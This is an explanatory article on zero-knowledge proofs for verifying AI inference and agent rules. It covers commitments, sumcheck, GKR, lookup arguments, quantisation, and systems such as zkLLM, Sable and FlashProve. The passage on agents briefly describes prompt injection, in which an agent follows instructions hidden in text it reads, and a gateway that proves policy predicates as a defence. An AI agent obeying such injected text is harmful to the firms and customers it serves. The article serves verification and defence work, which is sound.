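# Zero-knowledge proofs for AI systems: proving the whole inference pipeline or only the rules around it

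## What is being proved, and about which part of the system

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in theoretical computer science in 1985. It is now used in practice, mainly on blockchains, and researchers are applying it to AI. In AI systems, the statement is about a computation, for example that a particular model produced an answer or that a software agent kept a payment under a limit.

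### A small example

Suppose a landlord accepts only tenants who earn at least $3,000 a month, and an applicant who earns $3,450 would rather not reveal her salary. Her employer joins the figure to a long random string, runs both through a hash function and signs the result. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows how to work backwards from the fingerprint to the data. The fingerprint here is called a commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) says a commitment must be hiding, so that the landlord learns nothing about the salary from it, and binding, so that nobody can later pass it off as a commitment to a different figure. The random string is needed for hiding, because without it the landlord could hash every plausible salary until one matched.

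The applicant is the prover and the landlord the verifier. The statement, which both can see, is that the number inside this commitment is at least 3,000. The witness, which only she holds, is the number 3,450 together with the random string. Three properties make the exchange a zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: if she earns enough and both follow the protocol, the landlord accepts.
- Soundness: if she earns less, she cannot get him to accept, except with negligible probability.
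- Zero knowledge: he learns that she clears the bar and nothing else, not even by how much.

So many random strings are possible that one of them would almost certainly open her commitment as $9,000, although nobody could find it. The statement "there is an opening above 3,000" would then be true of any applicant. Balan and colleagues make the same point with the hash function SHA256, which must map some pairs of long inputs to the same fingerprint. Anyone can prove that such pairs exist without having one. The landlord needs a proof that the applicant knows a suitable opening, which cryptographers call a proof of knowledge. Proofs about AI need this too. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving the responses of commercial language models, requires a proof of knowledge because the claim is that the provider holds a valid record of the computation.

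In the original protocols, the verifier sent random challenges and the prover answered them. Most current systems derive the challenges from a hash of the prover's own messages, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform, so the prover can issue a single file that anyone can check later. Many proofs are also succinct, meaning they are short and checking them is much faster than repeating the computation. Succinctness and zero knowledge are separate properties. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving language-model inference, does not yet provide zero knowledge. A proof without zero knowledge still helps someone who wants to check a public model without rerunning it, but it does not protect secret weights, the numbers in the model set during training.

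Nothing in the landlord's proof shows that $3,450 is what the applicant really earns. For that he relies on the employer's signature.

### Circuits, virtual machines and formal proofs

Most proof systems need a computer program to be rewritten as an arithmetic circuit, which expresses the same computation as additions and multiplications over a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime. Engineers can design a circuit by hand for one particular computation. This circuit is usually efficient, but each new computation requires new specialist work.

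A zkVM is a virtual machine that runs an ordinary program and outputs a proof that it ran correctly. Specialists build one circuit for the machine, so everyone else can write normal code instead of building their own circuits. Running a program this way adds overhead to every step. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes the internals of a zkVM that Succinct Labs made for programs compiled to the RISC-V instruction set. Each instruction the program executes fills a row in a table. An addition takes a row of 34 field elements, because the row also has to record such things as the machine's position in the program, and a division takes 247. A purpose-built circuit can often add two numbers in one operation. The difference hardly matters for a business rule of a few lines, but it matters a great deal for a language model, which performs billions of multiplications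 for each word fragment it writes.

This field also uses formal proofs, which can be confused with zero-knowledge proofs because of the shared word. A formal proof is a theorem about all runs of a program. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The project behind it (Lean, 2026) gives the example of an AI that translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for every input up to a size limit. A zero-knowledge proof about the same library would cover one run, showing that the program turned the file behind a given commitment into a given output.

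A customer can't tell from the theorem whether a remote server ran the verified program or a different one. The zero-knowledge proof lets the customer check this, but it doesn't show that the program is free of bugs, so a careful firm might want both the theorem and the proof.

Engineers also use formal proofs to check the proof systems themselves. For the zkVM that Gunton examined, a Lean theorem shows that any row satisfying the addition constraints, from any valid machine state, describes a correct addition. Such theorems hold only under their stated assumptions. The theorem for one jump instruction assumed that the target address was a multiple of four, and standard conformance tests then exposed a missing step in the circuit in a case that this assumption had excluded. The bug blocks proofs of some legitimate runs, which is a failure of completeness, while the theorems addressed only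 soundness. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a similar caution about FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model wrote a reply. Its developers do not promise that their paper, Lean protocol and running code all agree.

### The parts of an AI agent

*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) distinguishes an AI model, the trained mathematical engine, from an AI system, the application built around it. An agent is an AI system whose model can call on other software to act. For example, a retailer's customer-service agent might be allowed to refund at most $200, and only to a verified customer. The work of handling a refund request passes through nine parts.

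| Part | What happens in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Prompt assembly | The retailer's software joins its hidden instructions, the order record and the customer's message into one text. |
| Tokenisation | A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments on which the model works. |
| Forward passes | The neural network runs from input to output and gives every possible next token a score. It runs again for each further token. |
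| Token choice | A sampling rule picks one token from the scores, often with some randomness. |
| Guard model | In some systems a second model reads the message or the draft answer and flags abuse or manipulation. |
| Fixed rules | Ordinary code checks that the amount is at most $200 and that the customer is verified. |
| Tool call | The agent sends the payment system a structured request, say for $140 on a certain order. |
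| Tool's reply | The payment system reports that it has paid, or why it has not. |
| Log | The retailer stores a record of all this. |

The tool's reply goes back into the prompt, so a single refund may take several passes through the sequence, such as one to look up the order and another to pay. Different firms tend to run different parts. The retailer assembles the prompt and writes the rules, a model company runs the tokeniser and the network on its own servers, and a payment company runs the refund tool. Each firm is best placed to prove its own part and may see little of the others.

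A claim to have proved "an agent's execution" means little unless one knows which parts the proof covers. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) divides an agent's turn into receiving the input, calling the language model, executing the tool and updating the agent's state, and it produces one zkVM proof for the whole turn. For the model call, the proof relies on zkTLS, a family of techniques for showing that data came from a particular web server over an encrypted connection. The proof therefore shows which server sent the model's reply, but does not cover how the server computed it.

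### Two proposals

One proposal is to prove the entire inference pipeline, from prompt to answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which announced FlashProve, describes the aim as having a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) sets out the usual form of such a proof. The statement consists of the model's public architecture, the prompt, the output and a commitment to the weights. The witness is the weights themselves, plus any intermediate values the proof system needs. The verifier accepts when the committed weights, placed in that architecture, turn that prompt into that output. The proof ties the answer only to the weights the provider committed to, so someone still has to connect those weights to a model that the customer has reason to trust.

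A provider can change more than the weights. *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?* (Kind, 2025) lists four guarantees that a user should want, namely that the provider left the input alone, used the requested settings, ran the requested model and returned the output unaltered. Song accordingly has the provider commit to the tokeniser, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule along with the weights. To save money, a provider can cheat by routing requests to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights at lower precision, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation or cutting back the model's reasoning. A customer who sees only the text will not notice if this happens rarely enough.

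*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest version of this proposal. Its proof covers the lookup that converts tokens into vectors, the network itself, and the choice of output tokens. It also attaches a proof to each tool reply, using zkTLS to show where the reply came from or a zkVM to show that the tool ran as claimed. The design is meant to guard against a malicious provider that swaps the model or invents a tool reply to steer what the agent does next. But even a proof of the whole pipeline doesn't show that a tool's reply is true. Song lists the truth of external tool outputs among the things his system does not protect, and a payment company's authentic server can still report a wrong balance.

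The other proposal is to prove only the explicit rules and state that the rest is unproved. For the refund agent, the retailer would commit to its policy and prove for each refund that the amount and the customer's status satisfied it. A gate, the component that carries out the action, would issue the refund only if that proof was valid. An evidence label would state what supports the claim about how the model came to suggest the refund. That support might be only the provider's word.

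Supporters of this approach start from what can go wrong with an agent. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) places a gateway between agents to address prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a customer's message. The gateway proves predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on private data. A compromised agent may well claim that it has complied with every policy, but it cannot produce a valid proof of a false predicate, because soundness holds even against a wholly malicious prover.

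The rules are also small, so proving them takes little computation. *VET Your Agent* (2025) recommended succinct proofs for an agent's local tools and small models, and other kinds of evidence for the large model at its core, because proving large-scale inference then took too much computation. The systems of 2026 have weakened that reason. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) raises an objection that holds however little computation a proof needs, which is that a model can run correctly and still produce a confident falsehood, and the inference proof will verify. That is true, but rule proofs have the same problem, since a proof that the customer's record was marked "verified" does not show that the person writing is that customer.

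The two kinds of proof catch different failures. If a fraudster's message gets the genuine model to approve a $5,000 refund, every forward pass is still correct, so an inference proof verifies, and only the rule stops the payment. Now suppose the model company quietly switches to a weaker model, which misreads order records and denies refunds to customers who are owed $80. No refund exceeds the limit and no unverified person receives money, so every rule proof verifies, and only an inference proof would expose the switch. A firm with enough computing power could have both. The dispute is over which to build first and how much a firm may claim about what it leaves unproved.

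### Who wants such proofs

Customers of model APIs have the clearest interest in proof of which model ran. Balan and colleagues note that customers may be paying for one version of a model and receiving a cheaper one, and that the drop in quality can be hard to spot by eye. Pogorelec describes a similar problem for outside evaluators, who test a model and then cannot confirm that the company serves the same one to the public. Rule proofs don't help either group because they don't show which model ran.

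Regulators may need either kind of proof. The European Union's AI Act calls for transparency and audits, while companies want to keep their models and data private. Balan and colleagues see proofs against public commitments as a way to satisfy both. Anthropic suggests also using proofs to check that developers comply with requirements to pace AI development. A regulator who must establish that the deployed model is the one that was tested needs an inference proof, but a rule proof is enough to show that an agent stayed within a legal spending limit.

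A firm may also deal with another firm's agent. Agents now commonly pass one another whole records, including sensitive fields, when the recipient needs only one fact, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* proposes sending a proof of that fact instead of the record. Other business claims do depend on the model. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, relays an example from FlashProve's developers in which a software company says that an advanced security model has checked its code for vulnerabilities, and its users cannot check the claim.

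## Why a forward pass is expensive to prove

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by several matrices, which are grids of weights, and applies a few other functions in between. Multiplying by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 16.8 million multiplications per token, and a model has hundreds of such matrices. Qwen2.5-32B, the open model on which *Sable* reports most of its results, has 64 layers with seven large matrices in each. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the total for a smaller model, with 7 billion weights and reading 2,048 tokens, on the order of 10¹³ multiplications.

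A modern GPU can do that within a second. A general-purpose proof system is far slower, because it writes every multiplication as a separate equation and then proves that all the equations hold. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times, so one second of computing would take roughly one to twelve days to prove.

In *The Cost of Intelligence* (January 2023), Cao, Cosby and colleagues tested the limits of the proof systems then available. They measured proving time and memory in six systems (Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2, Plonky2 and zkCNN) on increasingly wide and deep multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks of matrices and activation functions. They concluded that production use required a custom prover. Much of the progress since has come from such provers, which exploit the fact that a neural network consists mostly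 of matrix products.

### Checking a matrix product

Checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose a model reads 4,096 tokens at once, and a layer multiplies a matrix A, whose rows are the tokens' vectors, by a weight matrix B. If both matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, computing C = AB by the schoolbook method takes 4,096³, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, multiplications. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a faster way to check a claimed C. The verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. This requires three matrix-vector products, which take about 5 × 10⁷ multiplications in total, some 1,400 times fewer than computing C.

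For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (2, 3), Br is (28, 38) and A(Br) is (104, 236), which equals Cr. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (104, 239) and the check would fail.

The check misses an error only if r cancels it. When the entries of r are random elements of a finite field with p elements, this happens with probability at most 1/p. The prover must fix C before learning r, since otherwise it could choose an error that r cancels.

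Freivalds' check alone doesn't give customers a proof of inference, because the verifier has to read all of A, B and C. B may be secret, and A and C are internal values that the customer never sees. The check also saves no work for a single token, because computing Br takes as many multiplications as applying B to that token.

A prover can still use a check of this sort inside its circuit, in place of the full product. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) does this for an integer version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The circuit multiplies the entries of each matrix by powers of one random number and adds them up, which reduces the matrix equation to a single equation between numbers. For an a × n matrix times an n × b matrix, this cuts the number of constraints from the order of anb to the order of an + nb. When all three dimensions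 are 4,096, the number falls from about 6.9 × 10¹⁰ to about 3.4 × 10⁷.

### Sumcheck and GKR

The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check a matrix product without reading the matrices. It begins by turning each matrix into a polynomial. For a 2 × 2 matrix A, with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the polynomial is

a(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)A₀₀ + (1 − x)yA₀₁ + x(1 − y)A₁₀ + xyA₁₁.

When x and y are 0 or 1, the formula gives back the entries of the matrix. It also has values everywhere else, and those values generally mix all four entries. Cryptographers call it the multilinear extension of A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has one too, with 12 variables for the binary digits of the row number and 12 for those of the column number. If C = AB, then for every x and y

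c(x, y) = Σₖ a(x, k) · b(k, y),

where k runs over the columns of A. The verifier picks x and y at random, and the prover has to show that the sum on the right equals the value of c on the left.

For the same small matrices with x = 2 and y = 3, the claim is that c(2, 3) = 100. The exchange runs as follows.

1. The prover sends the polynomial g(t) = a(2, t) · b(t, 3), which here is (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 2t² + 18t + 40.
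2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random value, say t = 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
4. It remains to check that a(2, 4) · b(4, 3) is 144. The true values are 9 and 16, so it is.

If the prover had again put 51 in place of 50, c(2, 3) would be 106. To pass step 2, the prover would have to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random t almost always exposes the false one.

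With 4,096 columns, k has 12 binary digits, so the protocol takes 12 rounds. Each round replaces one digit with a random challenge and halves the number of remaining terms. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. In round j, the verifier checks that gⱼ(0) + gⱼ(1) equals the previous round's polynomial evaluated at the previous challenge. A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most the sum of the polynomials' degrees divided by the size of the field, which is 24/p for twelve quadratics over a field of prime size p. *Sable* uses a p of about 2.1 billion, so a cheat would succeed at most about once in 90 million attempts. That is too often when the prover derives the challenges from a hash, because it can retry in private, so *Sable* draws its challenges from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

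In a sumcheck, the prover's extra work grows with the size of the matrices, not with the much larger number of multiplications in their product. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) achieves the same rate for an entire network. For M operations on n × n matrices, the prover's time grows as Mn², and the proof's size grows only with the logarithm of Mn.

At the end of a sumcheck, the verifier needs the value of a at one point and the value of b at one point. B contains the model's weights, so the prover can open its commitment to them, which means proving what value the committed weights give at that point. A is the output of the previous layer, so the claim about a has the same form as the claim about c that started the sumcheck. The prover can run another sumcheck on that layer, then on the one before it, and so on back to the prompt, which the verifier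 knows. This is the GKR protocol, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008.

*The GKR Protocol*, a set of MIT lecture notes, starts from a simpler layer-by-layer check that would fail. The verifier looks at the two inputs to a disputed value, guesses which one is false and follows it back. The verifier catches the prover only by guessing right at every layer, so with D layers the chance is as low as 2⁻ᴰ. GKR avoids the guessing because the polynomial's value at a random point depends on every entry in the layer, and one false entry changes the polynomial almost everywhere.

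GKR can handle any layered circuit, but this generality slows the prover. Benno and colleagues cite a textbook comparison in which a general GKR prover takes many times longer than ordinary matrix multiplication, while a sumcheck designed for matrices adds a fraction of a percent to the running time. If a network consisted only of matrix products, proving it would be nearly as fast as running it in the same arithmetic.

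### Functions that are not additions and multiplications

Three other kinds of function sit between the matrix products. Attention compares a query vector from each token with a key vector from every earlier token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into proportions, which takes exponentials and a division. Normalisation rescales each vector, which takes a square root. Activation functions such as GELU and SiLU apply a fixed nonlinear curve to each number. None of these functions has a direct counterpart in a finite field. Even finding the larger of two numbers is awkward, because numbers in the field wrap around.

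Some of these functions are easier to check than to compute. In Wang's DeepSeek circuit, the prover supplies R, the square root of a value rounded down to a whole number. The circuit only checks that R² is no more than the value and that (R + 1)² exceeds it. For a value of 30, R is 5, because 25 ≤ 30 < 36. These comparisons still take extra constraints.

For most of the rest, provers use lookup arguments, which show that every result came from a table of correct answers. One version, LogUp, has four steps.

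1. Before any proof, the designers fix a table of allowed inputs with their correct outputs. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, uses tables of 65,536 rows, one for each possible 16-bit input.
2. The prover runs the model and commits to every input–output pair it used, together with a count of how often it used each row.
3. The verifier sends a random number β, which merges each pair into a single number, input + β × output.
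4. The verifier sends another random number Z. The prover shows that the sum of 1/(Z − a) over all the merged pairs a that it used equals the sum of m/(Z − v) over all the table's rows v, where m is the count for that row.

For example, let the merged rows be 2, 3 and 5, and let the prover have used 3, 5 and 3. With Z = 10, the first sum is 1/7 + 1/5 + 1/7 and the second is 0/8 + 2/7 + 1/5, and both equal 17/35. If the prover had used a false value of 4, the first sum would contain 1/(Z − 4), and the two sums would differ at all but a few values of Z, whatever the counts for 2, 3 and 5.

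The sums are long, so the prover adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, and proves this tree of additions with GKR. In an older method, the prover commits to one extra value for each fraction. Song removed 2.36 billion of these values from his prover by switching to GKR.

In a finite field of characteristic p, adding the same fraction p times gives zero, so a prover could hide a false value by using it exactly p times. *Sable* makes about 7.2 × 10¹¹ lookups for a sequence of 16,384 tokens, several hundred times p, so it splits them into 726 chunks and keeps a separate set of counts for each.

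The work a lookup argument takes grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table. Attention needs many lookups because it computes one exponential for each pair of tokens. Qwen2.5-32B does this in 40 parallel "heads" in each of its 64 layers. At 4,096 tokens, this makes about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ lookups, a fifth of *Sable*'s total. Quadrupling the length to 16,384 tokens multiplies these lookups by sixteen, to about 3.4 × 10¹¹, nearly half the total.

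Table size limits precision. A 16-bit input needs 65,536 rows, but a 32-bit input would need 4.3 billion. Benno and colleagues split large tables algebraically into smaller parts and process them in several passes. Two passes reduce the working memory for a table of 4.3 billion rows to on the order of 65,536 entries. Smaller tables are often precise enough. NanoZK's table for GELU has an average relative error of 0.026%, and replacing the non-linear functions with its tables changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, by less than 0.0001.

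Liang and colleagues avoid lookups by changing the network. They use a type of transformer that replaces softmax with a polynomial form of attention and activation functions with quadratics (az² + bz + c). The scale factors for normalisation and attention still need square roots and divisions, so the proof takes them as given. With 1,000 tokens and 12 heads, that makes 26,000 unproved numbers per layer. A wrong scale factor would go undetected unless someone else checked it. They propose giving that job to an independent worker, but their experiments do not include it. A provider would also have to convert an ordinary model before applying the method.

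### Floating point and finite fields

GPUs usually run language models in floating point, which stores a number as a few significant digits and an exponent. Most operations round their results, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterward leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 leaves 1. A GPU adds up thousands of products for each output, in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests it is handling. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores on different runs. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change too.

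A proof needs one exact answer at every step. Designers get it by quantisation, which replaces each number with a whole number times a fixed scale. At a scale of 1/128, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 94, because 0.7312 × 128 is 93.59. This represents 0.7344, a rounding error of about 0.003. *Sable* rounds both the weights and the inputs to matrix products to whole numbers from −127 to 127. It adds their products exactly, then rescales the total once.

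The whole numbers must also stay small enough not to wrap around. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 2²⁹, which is close to *Sable*'s limit of about 2³¹. If a sum passed the limit, an equation could hold in the field but be false in ordinary arithmetic, and a cheating prover could exploit that. Elliptic-curve proof systems use fields of about 256 bits, where wrapping is hardly a concern but each multiplication takes many machine operations. Neither field size suits a GPU's tensor cores, which are built for fast 8- and 16-bit matrix products. Xia and colleagues report that GPU provers did not use them until very recently.

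Quantisation makes the model somewhat worse. On Wikipedia text, *Sable*'s integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity than the 16-bit original, and its top choice of next token differs at 13.7% of positions. Two 8-bit versions of the kind firms already deploy have 0.7% and 1.6% higher perplexity. The gap is smaller on tests of ability. The integer model scores 81.8% on MMLU, a broad exam, where the original scores 83.2%, and 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the original scores 88.6%. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, also uses an integer model, which picks a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

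More precision would help in some parts of the computation. Computing softmax in floating point did not improve *Sable*'s accuracy, but keeping queries and keys at 12 bits instead of 8 closed 37% of the perplexity gap. Its developers estimate that proving the 12-bit version would take 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long at 16,384, because the extra bits are in attention, which already accounts for much of the proving time in long proofs.

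A provider might want to keep serving the floating-point model and prove the integer one on the side. But if the two differ on a single token, the proved model did not produce the text the customer received, and even an honest provider can't prove it. At a disagreement rate of 13.7% per token, a 20-token reply would match about one time in nineteen. The real rate is probably lower, since models are usually more certain about text they write themselves, but long replies would still often fail. The verifier could instead accept any token that scored nearly as high as the top choice. FlashProve has a similar optional policy, which tests a stored reply against a looser standard than the top choice. This tolerance also gives a dishonest provider some freedom to steer the reply.

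Exact proofs therefore require the provider to serve the integer model itself. *Sable*'s developers wrote software to do this. With one request at a time, it generates 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 for a standard 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 requests at once, it reaches 79% of that version's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to read the prompts.

### Memory and hashing

The prover must commit to the weights and to many of the intermediate values, including lookup results. One common method first lengthens the data with an error-correcting code, so that any change alters much of the encoded version and will show up in a few random samples. The prover then hashes the encoded data in pieces and hashes the results together in pairs until one hash remains. The other common method computes a weighted sum of millions of points on an elliptic curve. Both methods require the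 prover to process all the data.

Proving a forward pass involves a lot of data. For 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, *Sable* commits to about 6 × 10¹¹ intermediate values. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes, and the error-correcting code doubles that before hashing. The GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory, and the weights alone take up about 33 gigabytes at 8 bits each. *Sable* therefore works through the model one layer at a time, discarding intermediate values and recomputing them when needed.

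Smaller models also run into this memory limit. Xia and colleagues tested DeepProve, a prover for language models, on a model with only 270 million parameters. It used 60 gigabytes of the server's main memory at 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes at 1,024. Moving data took at most 8% of proving time in the cases they could time, so the main danger of running short of memory is that the proof fails outright. For instance, one step of fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has, but finished on an 80-gigabyte one.

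Weights are easier to handle than intermediate values because they stay the same between requests, so the prover can reuse one commitment to them. It still has to open that commitment in each proof, but the time this takes does not depend on the length of the text. When Xia and colleagues timed fine-tuning proofs on a 7-billion-parameter model, opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens. Opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at the shortest length and 54.6 at the longest.

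Designers can also choose a commitment scheme that trades larger proofs for faster proving. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block once with an elliptic-curve scheme and once with a hash-based one. The hash-based version cut proving time by about a third but made the proof seven times as large. It also used a smaller field, which may account for some of the speedup.

### Generating one token at a time

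The network runs again for each token of a reply, so proving every forward pass separately over the full text would repeat most of the work. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the passes would cover about 625,000 token positions in total.

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values that attention needs from earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. A prover could do something similar, but it would then have to prove that each step used the right stored values. It would also lose the reduction in proving work for matrix products that comes from processing many tokens together.

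Proving the finished transcript avoids both problems. Each position in a language model depends only on earlier positions, so once the reply exists, the prover can feed the prompt and reply through the network in a single pass. It then shows that the scores at each position lead to the token that follows. In the example above, that pass covers 1,499 positions, because the last token of the reply doesn't need to go through the network. *Sable* and zkAgent both work this way. However, the prover can't start the proof until the reply is complete, and one large proof needs more memory than many small ones.

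A single pass also doesn't stop the attention computation from growing with sequence length. *Sable* commits to 3.2 × 10¹¹ values for four sequences of 4,096 tokens, but 6.0 × 10¹¹ for one sequence of 16,384 tokens, because attention compares the later tokens with many more earlier ones.

### What engineering can still reduce

Xia and colleagues divided the proving time of several systems into categories and found that the largest category depended on the prover's design and the length of the text.

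| Prover and task | Largest cost | Share of proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments | 35.9% |
| zkLLM, the same layer, 2,048 tokens | Computing intermediate values | 44.0% |
| VeriLoRA, one fine-tuning step, 64 tokens | Opening commitments | 46.7% |
| Expander, one transformer block | Sumchecks | 80–85% |
| ZKTorch, a multilayer perceptron | Making commitments | 56.3% |

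This spread limits what any one improvement can do. Xia and colleagues cite a GPU design called Chimera that made sumchecks almost eight times as fast but whole proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. They also made four changes to zkLLM's software, but some saved time and others lost it, so the total only fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. *Sable*'s developers had more success by keeping the work on the GPU and replaying the same recorded instructions for each layer, since all the layers have the same form. Replaying was the main step in cutting one proof from 134 seconds to 101. Specialised chips may help too, but only three of the twenty accelerator designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed were tested on a neural network, and none on a language model.

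The largest savings so far have come from designing proofs for neural networks instead of treating the networks as arbitrary programs. The techniques include sumchecks for matrices, smaller fields, reusable commitments to the weights and single-pass proofs. Without zero knowledge, *Sable* takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it. Benno and colleagues give a factor of at least 100,000 for general-purpose systems.

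Current methods still require the prover to run the model in exact arithmetic, commit to its intermediate values and make a lookup for every pair of tokens in every attention head. Faster code and hardware reduce the time each operation takes, but the number of operations depends on the model. *Sable* notes that some current models use sliding-window attention in most layers, where each token attends only to a fixed stretch of recent text, and that this would remove most of the pairs. Xia and colleagues suggest running models in whole-number formats that a proof system can use directly, so that the GPU would produce the intermediate values while serving the customer. Both ideas change the model the customer uses, so a provider would have to weigh proofs that take less computation against the quality of its answers.

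## How far proofs of full model inference have come

In 2024, proving one forward pass through a mid-sized language model took about a quarter of an hour. FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November 2026, needs about nine seconds of GPU time per request for a model with 400 billion parameters when it proves two dozen requests together. At that speed, proving a short exchange costs less than a cent. Length is now the tighter limit, because FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, for the prompt and reply combined.

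### Systems before FlashProve

zkLLM, a research system from 2024, proved a pass through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. This took under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens on one A100, the data-centre GPU that Nvidia sold before the H100. The proof took up less than 200 kilobytes, and a verifier could check it in a few seconds. zkGPT followed in 2025 with a proof of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. The shorter time owes a lot to the model, since the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as that version of Llama 2.

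DeepProve, from the company Lagrange Labs, aims to prove complete replies. Its documentation, *DeepProve*, lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working from the first lookup of token vectors to the choice of the next token. The company also advertises proving time that grows more slowly than the model. That can't be true of the whole proving process, because the prover has to run the model, and a model of this kind uses every weight for every token. The tests by Xia and colleagues showed that memory has been the harder problem for DeepProve.

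Wang's framework for DeepSeek-V3 splits any network component too large for a single proof into rows and then into segments of fixed size. The prover proves each segment and merges the proofs step by step until one remains. That final proof has the same size and takes the same time to check however large the model is. The framework is designed to support all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3, but that is a weaker claim than a measured time for a complete proof, which someone planning a service needs.

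The first such timing for a very large model came from VerInf, an open-source system. Its developers proved a forward pass of 1,000 tokens through Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2025. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) reports that the proof took 14.3 hours on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's desktop computer for AI work, and filled 93.6 gigabytes. Checking it took longer, 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores. Such a proof could still serve an auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights, but it is too slow for customers.

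In August 2026 a company called Attestable reported a speed of 53 tokens per second on a single H100 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes these as alpha results for a quantised, whole-number model with a window of about 16,000 tokens. Attestable had not released any code or sample proofs at that point, so outsiders could not check the figure.

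### How FlashProve works

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. The code is public, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the measurements. The provider works in two stages.

In the offline stage, the provider encodes the model's weights and hashes the result into a commitment. This takes about 39 minutes on one H100 (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*) and leaves the provider with about 2.15 gigabytes of files to keep. Each client downloads about 6.5 megabytes once, including the commitment and a proof about it. Changing any weight changes the commitment, so the provider has to repeat this stage after updating the model.

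One commitment to the model's weights can serve about 16 million requests. Hash-based commitments that hide their contents usually have such a limit, because every proof opens a few positions of the encoded weights and the random padding that disguises them can cover only a limited number of openings. A service with a million requests a day would need a new commitment about every 16 days, which would add less than a thousandth of a second of GPU time to each request.

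The online stage begins after the model replies. The provider runs the prompt and reply through the model again and records every matrix product, rounding step and nonlinear function. It then proves that these steps used the committed weights and led to the given output. 杨 puts the number of sumchecks at about 2,000 per inference. The client needs only the commitment, prompt, output and proof. It learns the model's architecture, but not the weights or intermediate values.

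FlashProve makes its proofs non-interactive and binding with a hash function, BLAKE2, and uses no elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve schemes, but nobody knows of a comparable attack on hash functions. But a FlashProve proof takes up 18.78 megabytes, more than 90 times as much as a proof from zkLLM, which relies on elliptic curves.

Three design choices account for much of the speed.

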